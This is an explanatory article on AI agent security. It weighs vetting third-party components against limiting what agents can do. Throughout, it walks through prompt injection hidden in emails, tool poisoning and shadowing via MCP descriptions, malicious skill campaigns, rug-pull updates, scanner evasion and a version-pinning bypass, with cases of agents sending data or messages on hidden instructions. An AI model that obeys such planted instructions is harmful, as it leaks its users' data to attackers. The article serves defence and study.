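# Component Trust or Agent Capability: Where AI Agent Security Should Focus

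## What do "component trust" and "agent capability" mean?

AI agent security is the part of computer security that deals with AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions, such as sending mail or running code, over several steps. An agent acts with permissions that its owner gave it, so if it makes a mistake or is manipulated, it can delete a file, leak a record or pay the wrong person. Agents are recent, but much of the theory that researchers apply to them comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

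Security work on agents follows two broad approaches. Component trust reduces risk by establishing who made each component of the agent, what it contains and whether it has changed. A component is any part that someone else supplies, such as a model, a software package, a plugin or a remote service. The other approach starts from agent capability, which means everything a deployed agent can do. This depends on its tools, its permissions and how far it acts without approval. People who take this approach assume that something will go wrong and try to limit what the agent could then do. The two approaches are compatible, but people disagree about which should come first.

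### An agent that answers support email

A company might put an agent in charge of its support mailbox. The agent reads each incoming email, looks up the sender's orders in the customer database and sends a reply. Even an agent this simple has many parts, and the company will have written few of them.

| Part | What it does in the support agent | Typical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and writes either a reply or a request to use a tool | An AI developer, as a remote service |
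| Surrounding software | Assembles the model's input, carries out its requests, returns the results | A vendor or an open-source project |
| Tools | Read mail, query the database, send mail | The authors of the MCP servers |
| MCP server | Runs the program behind a tool, here the database query | The database vendor or a volunteer |
| Skill | Explains how to handle refunds and includes a script that works out the amount | A public marketplace |
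| Packages | Do routine jobs for the other programs, such as opening attachments | Many separate authors |
| Credentials | Open the mail account and the database | The company itself |

When an email arrives, the surrounding software joins the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, a summary of each skill, and the email into one sequence of text. The model receives this text and writes a continuation. If the continuation is a request to look up an order, the software passes it to the database server, which logs in with the company's credential and returns the matching rows. The software adds those rows to the text and runs the model again, repeating the cycle until the model writes a request to send a reply. The model never accesses the database directly, because other programs with real credentials carry out its requests.

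MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this standard. Mohiuddin's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes such servers as software that accepts tool calls and acts on external systems. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools once took up to M × N separate integrations, whereas any compliant application can now use any compliant server. This openness also means that people usually install servers straight from public code repositories, with no mandatory review. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. A server can be dangerous even if its author isn't hostile. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context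 Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that some implementations don't suitably constrain an attacker's input before it reaches the place where code runs.

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. *What are skills*, the introduction to the open Agent Skills standard, describes a skill as a folder with one required file, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. The agent sees only names and descriptions at startup and reads the full instructions when a task seems to match. If the instructions call for a bundled script, the agent runs it and receives the output, but the model does not read the script's code.

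Li and colleagues describe the resulting problem in set notation. Let A be the set of all actions the agent can take, and let Dᵢ, a subset of A, be the actions that skill i declares. The specification does not require the declaration to be complete or require the surrounding software to enforce it. A skill can therefore direct the agent to perform any action in A, including the undeclared actions in A \ Dᵢ. The refund skill might declare only that it reads the refund policy and calculates an amount, but in the support agent, A also includes reading any customer's record and writing to any address.

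### Instructions hidden in an email

Suppose someone emails a complaint about a late parcel and adds a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to fetch the last hundred customer records and send them to an outside address. No human reader would notice the line, but the model receives it in the same input as the company's instructions and may follow it.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. It showed that someone with no access to the system could steer it remotely, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves.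 Text on a web page could affect the assistant when it read the page, even if the text was invisible to the person viewing it. One of the possible attacks the paper lists closely resembles the support agent example. In it, an assistant reads mail containing instructions, obtains personal data and sends mail as instructed.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs pasted users' input into the text of a query, so the input could change what the query did. Engineers fixed this by sending the query and the values through separate channels, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, which is why Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

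The hostile email is not a component, because nobody chose or installed it, and a support mailbox is meant to receive mail from strangers. An attacker can also deliver hostile instructions through a component, for instance by writing them into a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning.

### The argument for component trust

Component trust rests on the claim that an agent inherits the intentions of whoever controls its parts. For example, the database server needs the company's credential and handles every row it returns. If the server's author wants to copy customer records, restricting the agent's other tools won't prevent it, because the copying happens inside the server while it does its normal work. Reducing the server's permissions to the minimum won't prevent it either, because the server needs access to those records to do its job.

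The company could let the server read records but block every route by which it could send them elsewhere. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this confinement, which it describes as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. But the barrier is also software, so the company would still have to trust whoever wrote it.

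*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's lecture on receiving the Turing Award for his work on Unix, examines how far this regress goes. Thompson altered a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. When the altered compiler processed the Unix login program, it inserted a back door that accepted a password known to Thompson. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes again. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and the binary compiler would go on reproducing them even though no source file contained them.

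Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His lecture's subtitle suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that the program is clean. This is close to the founding idea of component trust, which is to judge a component by where it came from as well as what it contains.

The argument now applies to skills. According to Li and colleagues, the specification puts an installed skill's instructions at the same level as those of the operator, the party that sets up the agent, and one approval at installation covers every later use. If the author later edits the skill, the approval users gave the earlier version still applies. Because so much depends on that one approval, it makes sense to decide carefully, and the vendor's guidance to users is essentially to install skills only from trusted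 sources.

### The argument for limiting capability

Thompson's lecture also supports the capability view. He concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a user from untrusted code, so a defender has reason to plan for cases where inspection fails. The capability view generalises this argument by holding that no one can fully vet every component or input, so the owner must limit the damage the agent can do.

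*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, applies this reasoning to the model itself. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that may misbehave, and enforcing the rules outside the model. It notes that attackers repeatedly got past model-based defences in computer vision and have since done the same with language models. The paper accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues against relying on them alone.

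A limit on an agent's capability can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. If the rules forbid the support agent to send one customer's data to another address, and a mechanism outside the model blocks the attempt, the data is not sent, whether the attempt came from a hidden instruction, a hostile skill or an error by the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, lists harmful behaviour by uncompromised models as a class of risk separate from adversarial data and deliberately planted back doors. Checking the origin of an uncompromised model would not reveal this risk.

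The principles behind this view also come from Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the permissions the task needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They valued least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, so limiting permissions also reduces the need for vetting.

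*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of harm without a malicious component. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The compiler was genuine, and its code had been correct until the company gave it permission to write to that directory. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart.

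A confused deputy is a program that someone else causes to misuse its legitimate authority. The support agent fits this definition because it has the company's access to the database while it works on a stranger's request. It is in a worse position than the compiler because it can also treat its input as new instructions, which the compiler never did with a file name.

The difficulty with the capability view is knowing what the task needs. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. An agent is given its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the agent works. For example, a support agent that is allowed to write only to the address it is answering can't forward a complaint to the warehouse, even though that might be what the customer needs.

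### Three meanings of "capability"

Writers on agents use "capability" to mean an agent's tools, its permissions, or the competence of its model, and an argument about one of these often does not hold for the others.

The support agent has a database query tool, and its permissions determine what the tool can reach. One credential might give access only to the orders of the customer who wrote in, while another gives access to the whole table and allows changes. The model is given the same tool either way. Model competence is how skilled the underlying model is, for example whether it can write a complicated query or find an unexpected way to finish a task. If the company switches to a more competent model, the tools and permissions stay the same, but the agent may use them in ways the old model would not have found. NIST also separates these, asking how risks vary with model capability, the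 surrounding software and tool use.

Agent capability means an agent's tools, permissions, and freedom to act without approval, not the competence of its model. An unsupervised agent with a mediocre model and an administrator's password has far more agent capability than an agent that has an excellent model but can only draft replies for a human to send.

In operating-system research, "capability" also means an unforgeable token that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. Hardy recommended these tokens as the solution to the confused deputy problem. The user would give the compiler a token that identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the code-security company Semgrep, proposes the same solution for AI agents.

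### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

Security engineers often use "trusted" differently from everyday speech, where it suggests that someone has checked the thing. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson adopts an NSA definition under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. In his example, an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is "trusted but not trustworthy".

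By this definition, the database server becomes trusted as soon as the company gives it the credential, even if nobody has read its code. The model is also trusted if it can send any record to any address with nothing outside the model to stop it. When *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for an untrusted model, it means a design in which the model's failure cannot break the policy. Every design still has some trusted parts, including the operating system and the mechanism that permits or refuses the agent's actions. Component trust is about making sure the trusted parts are trustworthy, while the capability approach is about reducing the number of trusted parts.

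Much of the documentation still uses "trust" in its everyday sense. The Model Context Protocol specification tells developers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a "trusted server", meaning a server that someone has reason to rely on.

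## How does a third-party component compromise an agent?

To use someone else's tool, an agent has to choose it, load its code and run it with some set of permissions. An attacker can interfere at each step. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews published attacks on agents' tools and sorts them by these steps, which it calls discovery, implementation and invocation. In ordinary software, a developer names a library and fetches a known version before release, so there is time to inspect it. An agent may choose, load and run a tool in the middle of a task, and it often chooses tools by how well their descriptions match the task.

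Yang and colleagues write the steps as functions:

- Discovery: resolve(intent) → tool identifier
- Implementation: load(tool identifier) → running code
- Invocation: invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

In the last line, T is the tool, θ is the set of arguments the agent passes to it, and C is the context it runs in, including credentials. The tool returns an output o and causes side effects Δ. When the support agent looks up an order, T is the database query, θ is the customer's number, C includes the company's database credential, and o is the list of orders. Δ should be empty because a lookup shouldn't change anything.

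Safe use of a tool depends on four conditions: the tool is the one its identifier refers to, it matches the intent of the request, its authority stays within bounds, and its code is uncorrupted. Yang and colleagues argue that breaking any one of these conditions is enough to cause harm.

### Choosing the tool

Most components come from registries, which are public libraries that programs download from, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who registers an MCP server under a name one character away from a popular one, so that an agent searching for tools installs the wrong one. Similar names can also cause errors inside the agent. Its software might match a malicious tool called "report" before it reaches the legitimate "report_finance", and send the malicious tool a query meant for the finance tool.

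An attacker can also compromise an agent through a tool's description, which the tool's author writes and the model relies on to choose a tool. If the attacker fills the description with words from common requests, the model may choose that tool over a legitimate one. Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which minor changes to tool descriptions significantly reduced strong models' accuracy in choosing tools.

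Language models also invent package names that don't exist. The same names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can predict them, register them and wait for someone to install them. Aikido's *Agent Skills Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* documents one such name, react-codeshift, which had spread through skills in 237 code repositories. All the copies came from one source, mostly by direct duplication. Aikido's researcher registered the name before an attacker could and tracked its downloads. An unused name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the skills' instructions, which is plausible, although a download count doesn't show who downloaded the package.

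### Loading the code

An agent can choose the right tool and still load hostile code. Installing a tool often installs the packages it depends on, and common package managers let a package run code during installation. The damage can therefore happen before the agent calls the tool, and a rule that checks each tool call would come too late to prevent it.

According to The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* (2026), the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm by stealing developers' npm credentials with scripts that run after installation, then using those credentials to publish malicious versions of packages. Developers responded by switching off installation scripts and using lockfiles, which record the exact package versions a project uses. The security firm Koi then found six flaws in four JavaScript package managers that let an attacker get around these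 defences. Three of the package managers fixed the flaws, but npm declined, saying that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

Starting an MCP server can also run unwanted code. An application launches a local server by running a command from its configuration, and the security company OX Security found that GPT Researcher let its users supply that command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any operating-system command they entered ran, even when no MCP server started. OX blamed Anthropic's official MCP software, on which many applications like this depend. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability, because the user can approve or refuse the change. That reply applies better to a person editing settings on their own laptop than to a public service that accepts settings from strangers.

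Hostile code can also be hidden in a tool that works. The Hacker News describes two AI coding assistants, with 1.5 million installs between them, that completed code and explained errors as advertised. They also sent the contents of every file the developer opened to servers in China, which a user testing their features would not have seen.

### Running it with the agent's authority

When an agent invokes a malicious component, the component can use whatever the agent can reach. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, note that a malicious skill can act through sessions where the agent is already logged in, so it needs no conventional software exploit.

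A single approval can be enough to give a component this access. In a test by OX Security, a malicious MCP server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of secrets and received it without the user being asked again. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that OX used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer model might have refused the second request. But Anthropic replied that "always allow" had worked as documented, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary.

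An attacker may also change only a tool call's arguments, leaving the tool and its permissions alone. For example, the support agent might send a genuine reply through a genuine mail tool, but to the wrong address.

### Hostile instructions in a tool's description

A third-party tool can compromise an agent through a hostile description, an attack called tool poisoning. Because the model's input includes the description of every connected tool, the attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, a study of malicious MCP servers, traces the weakness to the protocol's implicit trust in these descriptions, which models often treat as instructions from the user. It credits the security company Invariant Labs with showing that such attacks work in practice.

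In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent that used WhatsApp. The researchers connected the agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server of their own, which offered a simple tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. Later the second server supplied a different description, with instructions to address the agent's next WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. The agent followed these instructions and sent the history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

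The attack worked through the model's input, which combined text from both servers. The attacker's program never connected to WhatsApp, and the agent didn't need to call the attacker's tool. An audit of the WhatsApp server would therefore have found nothing wrong. Running each server in its own sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, wouldn't have kept their text apart in the model's input. Researchers call this kind of attack shadowing. It exposes an agent with ten servers to the least trustworthy one, even during tasks that use only the other nine.

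### Updates that turn hostile

The switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration is a delayed malicious update, often called a rug pull. The component is harmless when someone approves it and becomes malicious later.

Attackers have used the same method on real users. A package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm and let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Postmark had not published the package. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next, released in September 2025, added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Emails still arrived, and nothing in the agent's input looked different. If the support agent had used this package, the attacker would have received a copy of every reply, including the customer's order details. As with a hostile database server, limiting the agent's other tools wouldn't have prevented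 this.

A larger case followed on skills.sh, a public registry of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* counts more than a million skills in the registry. The researchers who uncovered the campaign described it in Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On 2 July 2026 someone copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copied skills were still clean when installs began on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document telling agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and similar secrets. That day the copied skills were eighth on the site's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

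The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The hostile command was in the setup document, which an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. Other skills in the family directed agents to that document. A reviewer who read only the main file of one skill would have missed the command. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

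By then the family had 1.7 million installs, counted across related skills. One person could account for several of these installs, and Zenity does not know how many users the attack affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names reserved for later use.

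The same attacker published two packages with similar malware on PyPI that month. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the hostile skills stayed up for about three weeks. This may be partly because people and companies have been watching PyPI for years. The attacks also differed, because the packages contained the code that does the stealing, while the skills only had instructions for fetching it.

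An attacker can also take over a component that people already trust. In July 2025, an outsider got destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding extension. The usual defence against hostile updates is to lock a component to an exact version, but the security firm AIR claims in *Plugin4Shell* to have bypassed this defence in four major coding agents.

### Skills whose text is the attack

A skill can be malicious without containing any malicious code. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that researchers audited all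 2,857 skills on the site that February, found 341 malicious ones, and attributed 335 of these to a single campaign.

Skills in that campaign looked like cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools. Their documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for Windows users to download a program and for Mac users to paste a command into the terminal. The Mac command led to Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was on other websites, so a scan of the skill's files would have found only an installation guide.

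SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472 malicious skills on ClawHub. By 16 February Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700, more than double its earlier count, though the malicious share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12% to 8%. Li and colleagues cite a count of at least 1,184 for a campaign that month in a major marketplace. These figures come from different searches and probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

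The ClawHub skills used text to get a conventional program running. A skill can also tell the agent to collect data and send it out with tools it already has, leaving no malicious program for a scanner to find. Some skill authors also try to hide the text, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers examples from an analysis of 35,878 skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and Nvidia.

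Uninstalling a skill may not undo its effects. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files in the user's folders, and any skill that can write to those files can change those instructions. Li and colleagues point out that the agent will then behave differently even in sessions that never load the skill.

### How often components carry each kind of attack

In its *Plug and Pray* report, OX Security tried to measure how common hostile text and hostile code are in open-source components. The report covered 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs on installation or loading. For skills, the corresponding figures were 26% and 0%. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44%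 of skills.

These percentages describe components that OX had flagged as suspicious, not all components, so 22% isn't the chance that a randomly chosen MCP server has tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine says explicitly that the MCP figures cover only flagged components, and it presents the skill figures beside them as a direct comparison. OX also sells software security products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that older checks miss these attacks.

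The 0% for skills is partly due to their format, because installing a skill doesn't normally run anything. But a skill can still contain instructions for an agent to install something that does, as the skills.sh campaign showed.

OX's remaining figures concern how much a buyer could check. OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where no outsider can confirm which code is running. OX also reported that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. The 82% must refer to malicious or flagged servers, since otherwise four in five of all servers would be malicious.

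If the 82% figure is right, most hostile servers were hostile from the start, and watching for changes would catch only a minority of them. But the figure counts components, not users. An attack like the one on skills.sh can reach more people than many obscure servers that were always hostile, because the component gains users while it is clean.

The results of other surveys depend heavily on what the scanner counts. In February 2026 Snyk, another security vendor, found a critical problem in 13.4% of the roughly 4,000 skills it scanned and some flaw in 36.8%. Those figures include careless mistakes, such as a password left in a file, as well as attacks. northecho-dev, a much smaller source, scanned the code of 1,139 MCP servers and flagged seven for tool poisoning, but a manual check confirmed none of them. Two were security tools that contained a suspicious phrase because they were built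 to search for it. A scan of source code also can't detect a description that a server changes later, so the result doesn't rule out attacks like the WhatsApp one.

### Why skills are harder to confine than plugins

Ag extensions have become more flexible and less restricted over time. Li and colleagues compare skills and MCP with the plugins OpenAI offered for ChatGPT until April 2024.

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
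|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A fixed list of operations, with typed inputs | Tools with structured inputs | Instructions in ordinary language |
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | Remotely or on the user's machine | In a sandbox or on the user's machine, depending on the product |
| What the user approves | The plugin, for one conversation | The server, and each action if the client asks | The skill, once, for all later uses |
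| Is the declared scope binding? | Yes | Partly, depending on the client | No |
| Review before publication | Mandatory | Not mandatory | Not mandatory in the major marketplaces |

A plugin could request only the operations on a list that OpenAI had reviewed. The model might still misuse one of them, but a reviewer could see them all in advance. Few developers adopted plugins, partly because writing one required knowing how to program and a plugin couldn't express a long procedure. Skills remove both obstacles by letting an author write almost anything, but this also makes it hard to list what a skill might cause an agent to do.

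Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports Noma Security's related argument that a defender can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, but nobody can list a skill's possible results by reading its file. A skill's instructions enter the model's reasoning, where their effect depends on the rest of the conversation. However, a publisher can change a remote MCP server at any time, whereas a skill's files stay the same until something updates them.

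Some weaknesses in skills depend on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. Other weaknesses come from the standard, which makes it optional for products to enforce a skill's declared list of tools. Claude Code uses the list to determine what to allow, while Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it.

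A company could still put every skill in a sandbox, but it would have to decide what the sandbox should allow. For a ChatGPT plugin, the list of operations determined this. The refund skill has no binding list, so the company can't tell whether a request to read the customer table is part of the job or an attack. Li and colleagues conclude that this prevents both users and auditing tools from checking whether a skill's confinement is adequate.

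## How can a component be verified, and where does verification fail?

A company that can't predict what a component will do can still gather evidence about it before installing it. The publisher can sign the component, a build service can record how it was made, a registry can review it, and a scanner can analyze it. The agent's software can then compare the component it receives with the approved version, and repeat the comparison later. Each check covers a different property, and an attacker only has to get past the checks the company uses.

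### Publisher identity and signatures

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The publisher hashes the file m with a function H, which produces a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and then computes the signature σ = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, H(m), σ), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact file.

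A valid signature on the refund skill shows the company which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the skill is safe. postmark-mcp's developer could have signed all sixteen versions, and the signature on the one that copied users' email would have been as valid as the rest. The company also needs to know whose key it is, because those signatures would have shown that one key holder published every version, but not that Postmark had nothing to do with them.

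Identity checks also fail when an attacker steals the publisher's credentials. The security company Pillar Security describes an attacker who used a stolen access token to take over an open-source project in under 45 minutes. The attacker also published a malicious editor extension that tried to use developers' AI coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. Checking which account published the extension wouldn't have helped if the attacker controlled that account.

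A familiar name on a marketplace is weaker evidence than a signature. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, up to 5,000 users may have been affected. Checking for Anthropic's signature would have exposed the malicious versions unless the attackers had its signing key. Thoughtworks still regards a known team and a controlled release process as grounds for more confidence, which is reasonable because they make some attacks harder.

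### Provenance records and bills of materials

A publisher can publish clean source code and sign a package built from different code. The company can check that the package came from the code reviewers read by using its provenance record, a signed statement that usually identifies the source repository, the exact version of the source and the service that built the package.

A provenance record is only as reliable as the build service that produces it. If the service unknowingly used Thompson's altered compiler, the record would correctly identify the clean source and the resulting package but miss the code the compiler added. A provenance record also can't reveal hostile code in the source itself. In the case Pillar Security describes, the attacker pushed two changes straight to the project's main branch, bypassing its protections. Those changes only defaced the project, but if they had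 been malicious, a package built from them could still have had an accurate record. A skill that is mostly text needs little building, so provenance adds little beyond the repository and version.

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product and their versions. An AI bill of materials also lists the models, datasets, prompts and other parts that shape an agent's behaviour. For the support agent, it would include the model version, the database server, the refund skill and the company's standing instructions. When researchers exposed the copied Paperclip skills, a company with such a list could have searched it for those skills instead of inspecting every machine.

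A bill of materials only lists components, so a hostile one can appear on it under its correct name and version. The list may also be incomplete, and it can't include the emails and tool results that enter the model's input while the agent works. If a supplier changes a remote model or server without changing its name, the entry goes out of date, and the company may not notice. The records also need protection. The attacker Pillar Security described deleted 97 of the project's releases, along with their bills of materials and the checksums used to verify downloads, so anyone relying on those records would have needed their own copies.

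### What a registry review can miss

A registry can refuse to list a component until someone has reviewed it. Approval shows that a particular version met the registry's rules on a particular day. It doesn't cover later versions, material the component fetches from elsewhere, or a change of owner. AIR counted 925 skills in active use whose repositories had been hijacked from their maintainers, and estimates that these skills reached 134,000 agents.

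In a June 2026 test, AIR exploited the fact that the content a skill fetches can change after the skill is scanned. The firm put a skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but it directed agents to a web address whose content AIR could change. Constantin reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and that AIR changed the content afterwards. AIR designed the new content to be harmless, and it collected only the user's email address.

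By AIR's own count, the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, which is a stronger claim than collecting email addresses, although the same method could have delivered worse instructions. The scanners correctly found nothing malicious in the file. A stricter reviewer could have rejected the skill for taking instructions from an address that its publisher could change, but that rule would also exclude some useful skills that read live documentation.

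### How well scanners work

Many scanners look for known malicious code, so they can miss a harmful skill written as ordinary instructions. Some scanners now use a language model to read a skill's text, so Red Hat (2026) is too pessimistic in calling that text the one part of a plugin with no automated defence.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner of this kind. It uses 41 rules to find risky wording and patterns. It also traces values through a skill's code and labels each one by how far it can be trusted and whether it is confidential. Suppose a script downloads a web page, adds some of the page's text to a command and runs the command. The text keeps its "lower trust" label throughout, so the scanner reports that whoever wrote the page can influence what runs. The scanner also checks where the skill installs software from and whether its code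 does anything the skill didn't declare.

A language model then reads the instructions and looks for places where untrusted content could control the agent or bypass the user's approval. This model has no tools, so hostile text might mislead it but can't make it act. It must quote the passage behind each suspected problem, and a validation stage checks all suspected problems against the skill's contents before the scanner reports them.

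Gandhi and colleagues compared their scanner with four others on a benchmark of 556 skills. It found 95.9% of the 390 malicious or suspicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the 166 normal ones. SkillSieve, the most conservative of the other four, wrongly flagged 0.6% of the normal skills but found only 55.4% of the malicious or suspicious ones. On a second benchmark of 1,000 skills, their scanner found 91% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign ones.

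Most of this performance came from the language model. The fixed checks alone found 68.2% of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 27.7% of the normal ones, while the model alone found 94.2% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. With the validation stage in place, adding the fixed checks to the model raised detection only from 95.8% to 96.0%. A scanner built this way therefore depends heavily on a model's judgement of text that an attacker may have written to deceive it.

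The researchers also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contained any. The scanner reported 59 problems, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them, rating 41 as low severity, 11 as medium and one as high. None of the affected skills was malicious. The instructions in one had the agent treat the details of a GitHub issue as the specification for a new feature and work without pausing for approval, so anyone able to write such an issue could influence what the agent did.

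The analysts read 52 of the skills by hand to look for problems the scanner had missed. They found nine weaknesses, eight of which the scanner had reported. It missed a skill that fetched content from a registry during installation, which then became standing instructions for later sessions. AIR's test skill relied on a similar gap, since what mattered was outside the scanned files. Finding eight of nine is weak evidence about skills in general, because the analysts chose repositories where the scanner had already found something.

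Another 34 skills were longer than the model's input limit of 120,000 characters, so the model didn't review their instructions. An attacker could pad a skill to exceed the limit. The scanner lists what it skipped, so a registry could refuse any skill with an incomplete review.

False alarms become a serious burden when malicious skills are rare. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000. At the first benchmark's error rates, a scan of those skills would correctly flag about 150 and wrongly flag about 4,200. The scanner did better on the GitHub skills, where the analysts rejected only six findings. Even at that rate, scanning a registry of a million skills would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms.

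Some skills are dangerous only in combination. One might copy passwords into a backup folder while another uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. To find such cases, the scanner builds a graph with skills as nodes and exchanges of data as edges, then looks for paths from sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. On a benchmark the researchers adapted for this task, it found 665 of 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged nine of 657 others.

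It also found two dangerous pairs among the GitHub skills. One combined a skill that reads old conversations with one that posts to Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in a stored conversation and ran each of two agents 12 times. The agent using GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message in two runs, and the one using GLM-5 followed the instruction in seven. The scanner had found nothing wrong with either skill on its own. A registry can't easily detect such pairs because it lacks information about what else a user has installed, so the user's own software has to check them.

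### Pinning, and how Plugin4Shell got around it

Pinning locks a component to the exact version that someone reviewed. The strongest form uses a hash, because any change to the files produces a different one. Coding agents often install plugins from Git repositories, which record versions of code. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a hash that is usually 40 characters long.

If the installed code matches the pinned hash, it is the code the reviewer saw. But the reviewer may have missed something, and the plugin may still fetch new instructions from elsewhere, as AIR's test skill did. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves a newer version.

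In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. When installing a plugin, these agents requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check which commit they received, so attackers could substitute different code.

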